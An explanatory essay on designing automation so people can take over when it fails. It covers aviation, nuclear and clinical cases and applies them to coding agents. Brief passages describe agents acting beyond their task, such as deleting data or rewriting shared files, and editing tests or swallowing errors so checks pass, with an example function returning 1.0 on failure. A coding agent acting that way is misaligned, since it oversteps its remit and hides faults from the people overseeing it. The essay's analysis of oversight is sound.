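# Designing AI assistance so that people can take over when it fails

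## What must a person be able to do to take over from a failed assistant?

Much skilled work now involves an assistant, meaning any automated system, AI or older, that does or advises on part of a task for which a person remains responsible. Examples include autopilots, programs that write software, and programs that warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions. When an assistant fails, the responsible person is usually expected to step in. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked for more than forty years whether that expectation is realistic and how designers can make it so.

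One often-cited case is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Over the Atlantic, an airspeed sensor began to give faulty readings. The automatic flight system detected the fault and shortly afterwards passed control to the crew. The aircraft then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up, and it crashed. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, a paper on ship automation, the accident report listed the absence of any training in flying by hand at high altitude as a contributing cause.

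The crew had to realise that the speed readings were wrong, and then work out what the aircraft was really doing with a main instrument out of action. They also needed controls that responded, and they had to be able to hand-fly at that height, which nobody had taught them to do. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* pairs the crash with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and draws the same lesson from both, that operators may be unable to examine the situation, find a solution and retake control when automatic equipment fails.

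In a takeover, a person assumes all or part of a task that the assistant was doing. Recovery ability is the person's capacity to notice a failure, understand the situation, regain control and bring the task to a safe state in the time available. People can be slower or less accurate after a failure than when they do the same task unaided throughout, according to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*.

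### Three settings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. A programmer gives a goal to Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, and it edits files and runs tests until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted. By default the programmer approves each action, but many switch the approvals off. Taking over means working out what the agent has changed, then either continuing the work or undoing the changes.

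Clinical decision support is software that reads a patient's record, test results or scans and offers the clinician advice, such as a warning that two drugs interact, a likely diagnosis or a suggested dose. The clinician still makes the decision, so taking over means setting the advice aside and reasoning through the case without it, and the hard part is recognizing when to do that.

In a refinery or power station, automatic controllers do the minute-to-minute work. Each one measures a quantity such as temperature and adjusts a valve or heater to keep it close to a target. Operators watch displays in a control room, and alarms sound when a value leaves its permitted range. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that normal running and shutdown may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. To take over, an operator switches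 a controller to manual and sets the valve directly.

### Four needs and a deadline

To take over from a failed assistant, a person must notice the failure, understand the current state of the task (including whatever the assistant has done to it), have working controls, and have the skill to use them. Lacking any one of these can prevent recovery even when the other three are in place. An operator may know which valve has stuck but be unable to move it because the only control runs through the computer that has just crashed. Bainbridge raised a similar worry that operators who have learned to rely on computer-generated displays may lose them in an emergency. She thought it sensible to wire the main process readings directly to instruments.

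All of this has to fit inside a deadline. Counting from the moment of failure:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time before harm

Controls and skill both affect the time an operator needs to act. An operator without a necessary control can't act at all, and one who is out of practice takes longer.

In an invented example, a cooling valve on a chemical reactor sticks, and the reactor will reach a dangerous temperature in 20 minutes. The temperature alarm sounds after 9 minutes. The operator then spends 8 minutes tracing the cause and 5 getting the backup cooling to take effect. The total is 22 minutes, which is two minutes too long. A designer could try to lengthen the 20 minutes or shorten any of the other three times.

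| Term | Before | Design choice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 9 min | An alarm that reports the stuck valve itself, without waiting for the temperature to climb | 3 min |
| Time to understand | 8 min | A display of what the controller has been doing and which readings it relies on | 4 min |
| Time to act | 5 min | One dedicated control for backup cooling, and regular practice with it | 2 min |
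| Time before harm | 20 min | A fallback mode, meaning a simpler, predefined way of working, that cuts the flow of reactants | 35 min |

Any single change in the table meets the condition, but the first three leave a margin of only one to four minutes, and some operators take longer than average. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied drivers whose automatic steering failed without warning. Response times varied systematically with the severity of the failure and with how much else the driver had to think about. Their model, which also allowed for variation within and between drivers, predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. So the condition has to be met even when the operator is slow and busy. Suppose the reactor has the better alarm, but the operator is already dealing with two other problems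 and needs 13 minutes to understand this one. The total is then 21 minutes, which is too long.

The deadline is different in the other two settings. Code sitting in a repository mostly does no harm while a programmer reads it, so the deadline can be hours or days away. Some actions allow no such delay. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person has to notice a mistake in that email before it is sent, just as a clinician has to notice one before the patient receives the drug.

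### Bainbridge's argument

In a 1983 paper, Bainbridge argued that automating a process tends to damage the abilities a person needs to take over. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. Nobody chose these leftover tasks as a sensible job for a person, and they include handling abnormal conditions, which are the hardest cases.

Something similar happens with coding agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, which tests AI capabilities, includes results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A person working alongside it would tend to be left with the tasks it never gets right. Agents have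 improved since, but Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, so more than half still need a person or go unfinished.

A person who takes over also needs recent practice at running the process by hand. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Operators lose this fine timing when they stop using it. After a long spell of watching a machine, Bainbridge argued, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Such a person has to wait for the result of each move before making the next, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading means a fault in the plant or a mistake in their own correction. The loss matters more because a plant that needs a takeover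 probably needs unusual handling too. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they build that knowledge by acting and seeing what follows. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Aviation guidelines now recommend regular manual flying for this reason.

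Automation also takes away an operator's running knowledge of the plant, a loss that is easier to overlook. Someone controlling a plant by hand builds up a mental picture of it over time. This picture consists less of raw readings than of conclusions, for instance that a tank is filling slowly and will need attention in ten minutes. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm can't prepare this way and has to act on very little information. If the "understand" row of the reactor example were 15 minutes, even an instant alarm would come too late.

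Bainbridge thought operators could not simply watch more closely, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A deeper difficulty is that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more variables, nobody can check those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

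The worry about monitoring has experimental support. Barry Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when they controlled a system manually than when they monitored an automated one. Reliability seems to aggravate the problem. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, calls this the automation conundrum, in which a supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as the automation becomes more reliable. Bainbridge had already noted that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

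The 1983 paper reports no experiment of its own, though, and some of the studies it draws on found that automation helped. In a cockpit simulator, where a pilot has many things to do at once, overall control was better with an autopilot than without. In another study, pilots reported planning further ahead under autopilot when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to steer. These studies suggest that a working assistant can help a person handle a failure elsewhere, and that Bainbridge's argument is strongest when the assistant itself fails.

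The loss of running knowledge surely carries over to coding agents, because the programmer may have been away for a while. The tasks have also grown long. METR measures them by a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. This measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time an agent works alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

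In practice, agents mostly work for much shorter stretches between human contacts. In Anthropic's data, which run to early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and at the peak in January only one turn in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. Those figures cover interactive sessions and are now almost a year old. At the other extreme, in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the developer Juraj Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which agents built 11 features of a phone app over 14.6 hours, while another agent approved the plans and merged the results. The length of a run matters for a takeover because the programmer's understanding of the work goes out of date while the agents run. The difficulty of the task in human hours also matters, since it roughly indicates how much work the programmer has to reconstruct.

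Some programmers do seem to monitor their assistants. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a count of interruptions doesn't include failures that nobody caught.

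### Four ways an assistant fails

Which of the four needs causes the trouble depends a good deal on how the assistant fails.

The assistant may stop, as the autopilot on flight 447 did, or as a coding agent does when it crashes. People usually notice this quickly, then spend most of their time understanding the situation. They must take over suddenly, with the task half done and often in the same conditions that the assistant couldn't handle. Even so, Bainbridge preferred obvious failures to a gradual loss of performance, which she thought made monitoring harder.

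Wrong output is harder to notice. If decision support suggests ten times the correct dose, the number appears in the same box as a correct dose would, and the clinician needs independent evidence to doubt it. In Blahunka's overnight run, the agents that wrote the software supplied tests and a screen recording as proof that each feature worked. Two reviewing systems then found 127 problems, about 36 of them real bugs.

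An assistant can also exceed its limits slowly. For example, a controller might hold a tank at the right temperature by opening the cooling valve a little further every hour. The temperature looks normal until the valve is fully open and the controller can't cool the tank any further. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault in this way until the trend is beyond control. There may have been plenty of time to prevent harm when the fault began, but most of it passed before anyone knew they had to act.

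An assistant may instead act beyond its task. A coding agent asked to repair one test might also rewrite a configuration file that other programs share, or delete data that looked unneeded. The repaired test may work, so a programmer who checks only that test will find nothing wrong. Decision support that only displays advice cannot fail this way, because it has no tools to act with. To take over from an agent, the programmer needs to be able to stop it immediately and then see a full list of what it touched, including files unrelated to the request.

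## Does more automation make recovery harder?

Bainbridge compared automated work with manual work, but most designers have already decided to automate something and must choose how much. An assistant for air traffic controllers could highlight aircraft that may come too close to each other, recommend a new altitude for one of them, or send the instruction itself. These options differ in their degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the assistant does, from gathering information to choosing an action to carrying it out.

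Researchers usually divide a task into four stages. In a hospital, software at the first stage draws attention to abnormal symptoms. At the second it combines them into a diagnosis, at the third it recommends a treatment, and at the fourth it delivers the treatment, for instance through an automatic infusion pump. The degree of automation rises as the assistant takes on later stages, and also as it does more within a stage, such as offering one treatment instead of a list. Some systems can't be ranked this way. If one hospital automates the whole diagnosis and leaves the treatment to the doctor, while another does the reverse, neither is clearly more automated.

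### The lumberjack effect

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues proposed that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the assistant works and worsens it when the assistant fails. They named this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. They attribute the worse performance to a loss of situation awareness, a person's up-to-date knowledge of what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) described two ways people lose it. They look less at an automated process, and they remember less about actions they did not choose themselves.

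One experiment in the talk had participants steer a simulated robotic arm past hazards to a target, judging the arm's position from three camera views. One group steered entirely by hand, a second steered with an orange line on the screen showing the correct path, and a third had an autopilot that followed the line. Participants practiced for hours and then completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, the researchers fed in wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

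In the normal trials, speed and accuracy improved with each step up in automation. On the seventh trial, the line was equally wrong for everyone who used it, but the autopilot group did worst. People who had steered along the line themselves got much of the benefit of automation in the normal trials, and on the seventh they did only slightly worse than those who had worked by hand.

### What 18 experiments found

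The broadest evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which statistically pooled the results of 18 earlier experimental studies. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a study qualified if it varied the degree of automation and measured both performance on the automated task and either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness beforehand.

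The studies measured different things, from the time taken to find a fault to the accuracy of a decision, and few reported effect sizes, so the researchers compared rankings. Within each study, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, counting differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Each pair of conditions scores +1 if the more automated one did better, −1 if it did worse, and 0 if they tied. Tau is the sum of these scores, adjusted for ties and scaled to lie between −1 and +1. For example, if a study compares three degrees of automation and the highest beats the other two, which tie, two of the three pairs score +1 and the third scores 0, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

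| Measure | Studies | Average tau | As automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |

These numbers measure how consistently the results pointed one way, not how much worse anyone did, so a designer can't convert −0.34 into seconds of delay. The evidence is strongest for the routine benefit. The figures for breakdowns and situation awareness are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which is defensible here because the researchers had predicted the direction. Individual studies also disagreed about situation awareness, which fell with more automation in five of the 11 studies, did not change in four, and rose in two.

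The harm appeared to rise most when the assistant went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. Six of the studies compared systems on either side of that step. Tau averaged +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, which fits the idea that choosing actions keeps a person's understanding up to date. The −0.90 is worth following up, but it is far less certain than it looks. Only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

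Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, so they doubted earlier researchers' suggestion that a medium degree might be best. They advised keeping people somewhat involved in choosing and carrying out actions when being able to take over is very important.

### A test with nuclear operators

In 14 of the 18 studies, the participants were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, thought this left the effect unproven for professionals doing complex work. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they examined the other four studies separately. With more automation, airline pilots did better in routine work in one study and military personnel did worse in another, while the remaining two studies found no difference. Only one of the four,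 with air traffic controllers, measured how well participants worked by hand after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect.

Four studies are limited evidence. One had six participants and another had three in each condition, so these two could have detected only a very large effect. The controllers' results leaned towards the lumberjack prediction, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Hardly anyone had tested the claim on people who knew the work.

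Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using data that colleagues had collected in 2002. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant and its control room. They used a computerised procedure system, software that guides operators through a written procedure. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedure.

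The crews began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of these failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open. The automation couldn't continue because the plant was not in the state its next step required. The right response was to shut a second valve in the same line, called a block valve. A new disturbance followed, such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump, and then an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Both brought the relief system back into use, so the crew had to close the block valve quickly to keep the reactor from cooling too fast and losing coolant.

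According to the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have known less about the plant and coped worse with the stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning found that automation had no effect on the crews' response time, performance or workload, and that situation awareness rose with automation. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give the size of the effect on situation awareness as 0.30, meaning that the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the relevant variation in scores.

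The slides describe three other studies. In one, at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, the participants worked alone and could ignore the procedure system. One slide describes the participants as mostly engineers, while another describes them as licensed operators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when a crew had lost track of events. They found 17 candidates, had plant experts examine each one, and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. This was an exploratory study of high automation, so it provides little evidence about whether less automation would have been better. A 1998 study compared realistic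 scenarios with more and less automation. Its results were ambiguous, and when Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check how the scenarios had been classified, they found that almost any classification was possible.

### The dispute over the nuclear study

Wickens and colleagues made five objections in 2020. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), and continued the argument in later articles.

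One objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns an assistant that disappears or makes mistakes, whereas in the simulator a valve broke and the procedure system kept working. Wickens and colleagues thought it quite plausible that a working assistant would help a crew to manage a fault in the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which reviews three aviation events, that this definition of failure is too narrow. Automation often goes wrong because of the sensors and equipment around it, and the operator has to cope whichever part is at fault.

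The crews did face a common reason for a takeover, an assistant that couldn't continue. But an assistant that stops is fairly easy to notice. The experiment didn't include a failure like the misplaced orange line, where the assistant continued with bad information without indicating any uncertainty. It therefore can't show that experienced crews would catch that kind of failure equally well at every degree of automation.

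Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator might know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios in other simulator work, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself used indirect signs of awareness, such as failing to respond when an alarm did not sound. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't fix the measure. Ratings given after a scenario can't show what an operator knew when the valve stuck, so the rise in awareness is weak evidence against the effect.

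With only eight crews, the experiment might have missed a real loss of performance. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection best, by adding comparable data from two more scenarios in the same series and repeating the analysis. They calculated that the larger data set had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, but they still found no sign of one in response time or performance. They could have missed a smaller effect, but a large, general one seems unlikely, at least for this task.

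The study also had no measure of routine performance, as its authors acknowledged. Wickens and colleagues objected that nobody can test a trade-off by measuring one side of it. They are right about the full lumberjack effect, but a designer worried about recovery mainly needs to know how people perform after a failure, and can learn from a study that measures only that. The line between routine performance and performance after a failure is also unclear. In a table published in 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning listed this experiment's performance result under routine work and left the space for performance after a failure empty.

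As automation increased, the operators reported more difficulty keeping up with the procedure and poorer cooperation with the system, which fits the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because the questions asked directly about the matter in dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the operators may simply have been unused to the new system or disliked it, and that the lumberjack effect is a prediction about performance, not impressions. The ratings do not show that anyone recovered more slowly. They may still be an early warning, because experienced operators often sense that they are losing control before it affects the result, and these crews might have had less spare capacity to handle a harder fault.

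Wickens and colleagues concluded that it is still unclear whether the effect holds for complex work. The nuclear study makes it unsafe to apply the laboratory findings to a control room without further evidence, though it doesn't refute them.

### Later tests

A direct laboratory test in 2025 found that more automation slowed recovery. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, an assistant highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely. These students had to judge which pairs were in danger and act. For the other half, the assistant found the dangerous pairs and moved one aircraft in each to a new altitude. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six without warning. The students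 who had been making the decisions resolved the missed conflicts faster.

The two levels of automation compared here fall on either side of the step from analysis to action that the meta-analysis identified, and in this experiment the assistant itself failed. In both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. Less automation could therefore make recovery harder if it leaves a person with too much to do.

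Experience doesn't remove the problem altogether. Wickens also described a study of 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. They used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. It was reliable until it gave advice that would send one aircraft towards another. Many more people failed to keep the aircraft apart after that first bad recommendation than after good ones. A display of the aircraft's altitudes prevented much of this drop in performance. Everyone had the same decision aid, so the study doesn't show whether a lower degree of automation would have helped.

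Several other recent experiments measured only routine performance. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared degrees of automation for controlling a simulated steam generator. The best results came from two schemes they call "consensual operation" and "high automation". In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment with software agents, people correctly identified more targets when the agents acted with their consent, or acted unless vetoed, than when people worked manually. Results like these are good reasons to automate, but they don't show what happens when the automation fails.

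None of these experiments put a person in charge of a modern AI agent that then failed. The closest work is an argument in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke think AI decision aids often replace the human analysis they were meant to support, leaving the person as a passive supervisor. If so, a program that gives a doctor a finished diagnosis and treatment may be more like the autopilot than the orange line, even though the doctor formally makes the decision.

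### How much to automate

When a person may have to take over quickly, the laboratory evidence favours automating the gathering and analysis of information first, and being more careful about automating the choice of action. A coding agent could trace a bug, show which lines cause it and suggest two repairs for the programmer to choose between. This example extrapolates from studies of air traffic control and robotic arms, and working this way would make the agent slower. For trained crews in a complex plant, the evidence doesn't justify limiting automation on the principle that more of it must make recovery worse, or assuming that experienced people will cope.

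Automation also varies by function, so its degree cannot be measured on a single scale. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that had written their policies around a fixed scale of automation levels. Several abandoned the scale because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that have no natural order. The designer of a coding agent can similarly choose a different degree of automation for each task. The agent might run tests without asking, propose code changes for approval, and be unable to delete data.

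For each such function, some arithmetic helps. Let *b* be the extra time that more automation saves on a task when it works, *L* the extra time lost when it fails, and *p* the chance of failure. On average, more automation pays if

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *L*

Suppose that letting an agent apply its own repairs saves five minutes per task compared with asking for approval, and that one repair in 50 is bad. For each bad repair, the 49 good ones save 49 × 5 = 245 minutes. The designer should let the agent go ahead if *L*, the recovery time added by the programmer's weaker grasp of the code, is less than that total of about four hours. If the agent improves until one repair in 500 is bad, the limit becomes almost 42 hours. The programmer will probably also check less carefully by then, so *L* may grow, and nobody has good measurements of how fast.

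An average like this is useful only when the loss is recoverable. The chemical reactor in the earlier example would reach a dangerous temperature in 20 minutes, and with the better alarm its operator needed 16. If the operator took five minutes longer to understand the situation because of more automation, they would be a minute too late, however much time the automation had saved on ordinary days. The designer would then have to leave more decisions to the operator or make up the time another way, for instance with a fallback mode that slows the reaction.

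## How does an assistant hide a fault by compensating for it?

In hidden compensation, an assistant corrects for a fault without reporting it, so the fault stays invisible while it grows, as with the cooling valve that opened a little further every hour. This can leave a person with much less time to take over than an assistant that does the same share of the task but reports the fault.

Engineers call the automatic controllers in an industrial plant feedback controllers, because each one keeps comparing a reading, such as the level in a tank, with its target and correcting the difference. Most of them also respond to differences that have built up over time:

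valve opening = usual opening + *a* × (current error) + *b* × (sum of past errors)

An engineer chooses the constants *a* and *b*. Because of the last term, the valve can stay further open than usual even when the level is back on target. So an operator who sees a steady level can't tell how much correction is needed to maintain it.

### A leaking tank

Suppose a pump draws 5 litres per second (L/s) from a 3,000-litre tank. An inlet valve lets in 10 L/s when fully open, so it normally stands half open. Then a leak starts and grows by 0.1 L/s every minute.

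If the valve stays half open, the tank loses 3*t*² litres in *t* minutes. By minute 10 it has lost 300 litres, a tenth of its contents, and is leaking at 1 L/s. Suppose a low-level alarm sounds at that point.

If we add a controller that holds the level tightly, it opens the valve by one percentage point per minute to match the leak, and the level stays flat until the valve is fully open at minute 50. The level then falls as it would have from the start without a controller, so the level alarm sounds only at minute 60, when the tank is 300 litres down and the leak has reached 6 L/s. An alarm on the valve, set to sound at 60% open, would have sounded at minute 10.

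| Design | Alarm sounds | Leak at that time | Water already leaked | Unused inlet flow | Time from alarm until the tank is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed valve, low-level alarm | Minute 10 | 1 L/s | 300 L | 5 L/s | 22 min |
| Level control, low-level alarm | Minute 60 | 6 L/s | 10,800 L | None | 22 min |
| Level control, alarm at 60% valve opening | Minute 10 | 1 L/s | 300 L | 4 L/s | 72 min |

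The last column applies only if nobody acts. The controller makes the tank last 50 minutes longer, but it also delays the low-level alarm by 50 minutes, so the operator has no more time to respond than with a fixed valve. The operator is also worse off, because the leak is six times as large and the inlet flow is already at its maximum. Stopping the pump would still work, but it would cut off whatever the pump supplies. With the valve alarm, the operator can use all of the extra 50 minutes.

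### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. With less thrust on that side, the aircraft tended to turn and roll right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel left. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder.

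| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Three engines speed up after a routine reduction in power, but the outer right engine fails to follow |
| 10:12:30 | The autopilot is holding the wheel about 7° to the left |
| 10:12:42 | The engine flames out |
| 10:13:10 | The wheel is about 20° to the left |
| 10:13:43 | The wheel reaches 22.9°, the most the autopilot can apply |
| 10:13:58 | The wings, until now tilted slightly left, pass through level as the aircraft rolls right |
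| 10:14:33 | The aircraft is banking 23° to the right |
| 10:14:50 | The bank reaches 64°, and the captain disconnects the autopilot |

The aircraft rolled over and dived. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after it came out of the clouds. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries, and parts of the tail broke off.

The crew knew the engine had failed, and the flight engineer was trying to restart it. But they didn't know how much correction the autopilot was applying, or that it had none left. The autopilot controlled roll using only surfaces on the wings. It could not use the rudder, the movable part of the tail fin, which counters uneven thrust more efficiently. Under Boeing's training manual, pilots were to adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and then disengage the autopilot. The captain was focused on the falling airspeed and applied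 no rudder before losing control.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". That is a fair description of the first few minutes, when the wings stayed nearly level. But in the last 50 seconds, the growing bank was visible on an instrument next to the airspeed indicator, and the captain missed that too. The autopilot's hidden compensation explains why the crew had so little early warning, but not why the captain overlooked the later signs.

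The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and they listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Their report contained no recommendations about the autopilot's design.

### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman blamed accidents like this one on design, not on automation itself. He argued that automatic equipment worked well in normal conditions but gave people too little feedback about what it was doing.

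Norman's other main example comes from a report that an airline captain sent to a NASA safety database in 1987. At 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the number 3 tank was losing fuel, although all three engines were drawing from the number 2 tank. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft started to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. The second officer came back and reported that fuel was streaming from the wing. By then the imbalance was about 2,000 pounds, and the autopilot had been correcting for it all along.

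On both flights the autopilot moved the pilots' own control wheel, so its corrections were visible. Nobody on the leaking aircraft noticed the wheel until the second officer's remark made the captain look around. Norman later took part in an informal replay of the leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer missed the turned wheel again, even though he had read the original report.

To show what was missing, Norman compared a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. If an engine slowly lost power, the autopilot would correct for it silently. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the cause. The remark would help even if the first officer didn't understand the problem. The second officer on the leaking aircraft didn't know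 why the gauge was falling either.

Norman also pointed to a 1979 crash on Cape Cod in which automation played no part. The captain, who was flying, had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer didn't realise, partly because this captain hardly ever answered routine callouts. Norman concluded that silence causes the trouble, whether it comes from a machine or a person.

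The crash also weakens the comparison, because it shows that a human pilot may not speak up either. Norman's evidence consists of accident and incident reports, an informal replay and a thought experiment. He planned a formal experiment but did not report one. In the fuel-leak case, a remark clearly started the search. Flight 006 is harder to judge. The first officer told the captain that the aircraft was banking, but only around the time the autopilot came off. A remark about the wheel a minute and a half earlier might have prompted the captain to use the rudder, or he might have been too absorbed in the airspeed to take it in.

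Norman suggested, plausibly, that designers leave such feedback out because the controller works without it, so the design looks finished. He thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report a growing rudder correction or an unexpected loss of fuel. The unsolved problem in 1989 was how to make it report anomalies that nobody had foreseen.

### Patients on automatic support

Medical equipment can hide a patient's deterioration in the same way. Oxygen is the easiest case to calculate. At sea level, the pressure of oxygen deep in the lungs, in millimetres of mercury, is roughly

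oxygen pressure = 713 × (fraction of oxygen breathed) − (carbon dioxide pressure ÷ 0.8)

A healthy person breathing air (21% oxygen) has a carbon dioxide pressure of about 40 mmHg and an oxygen pressure of about 100. Suppose strong painkillers slow a patient's breathing until carbon dioxide reaches 80. On air, the patient's oxygen pressure falls to about 50. A finger-clip monitor measures how much of the blood's capacity for oxygen is in use, and its reading drops far enough below normal to sound an alarm. If the same patient is breathing 40% oxygen, the oxygen pressure is about 185 and the reading is normal. A nurse who watches only that monitor won't see that the patient is breathing too little.

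A plain oxygen mask can do this without any controller. Some ventilators adjust the oxygen automatically to keep the monitor's reading within a target range, much like the controller on the tank. If the patient's lungs get worse, the machine might go from 30% oxygen to 60% while the reading stays the same. Other ventilator settings adjust the pressure of each breath to deliver a target volume of air. A patient struggling for breath may pull in more air, and the machine then gives less help. With insulin pumps that respond to blood sugar, an infection can push up the dose while the sugar level stays close to its target. Blood pressure can also stay close to its target while a nurse or a machine keeps increasing the drug that supports it.

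All this follows from how the equipment works, but it doesn't show how often treatment is delayed as a result. Staff also count breaths and examine the patient, and in intensive care they often measure carbon dioxide directly.

Clinicians partly solve the problem by recording the support along with the result. The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, adds two points for anyone receiving extra oxygen. Intensive-care doctors divide the oxygen pressure in the blood by the fraction of oxygen breathed. For a patient with a pressure of 90, the ratio is 300 on 30% oxygen but 150 on 60%, so the decline shows up even though the pressure hasn't changed.

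### Code that hides errors

A coding agent that runs a program's tests, edits the code and runs the tests again is a feedback loop too. Its target is zero failing tests. A tank controller can't move its own level sensor, but an agent can often edit the tests. It can also write code that turns an error into an ordinary-looking result:

```python
def exchange_rate(currency):
    try:
        return fetch_rate(currency)
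    except Exception:
        return 1.0
```

This function requests the exchange rate between a currency and the dollar from an outside service. If the request fails for any reason, the function returns 1.0, and a shop that uses it will treat 10,000 yen as 10,000 dollars. No error message appears. Any test that runs while the service is working will pass.

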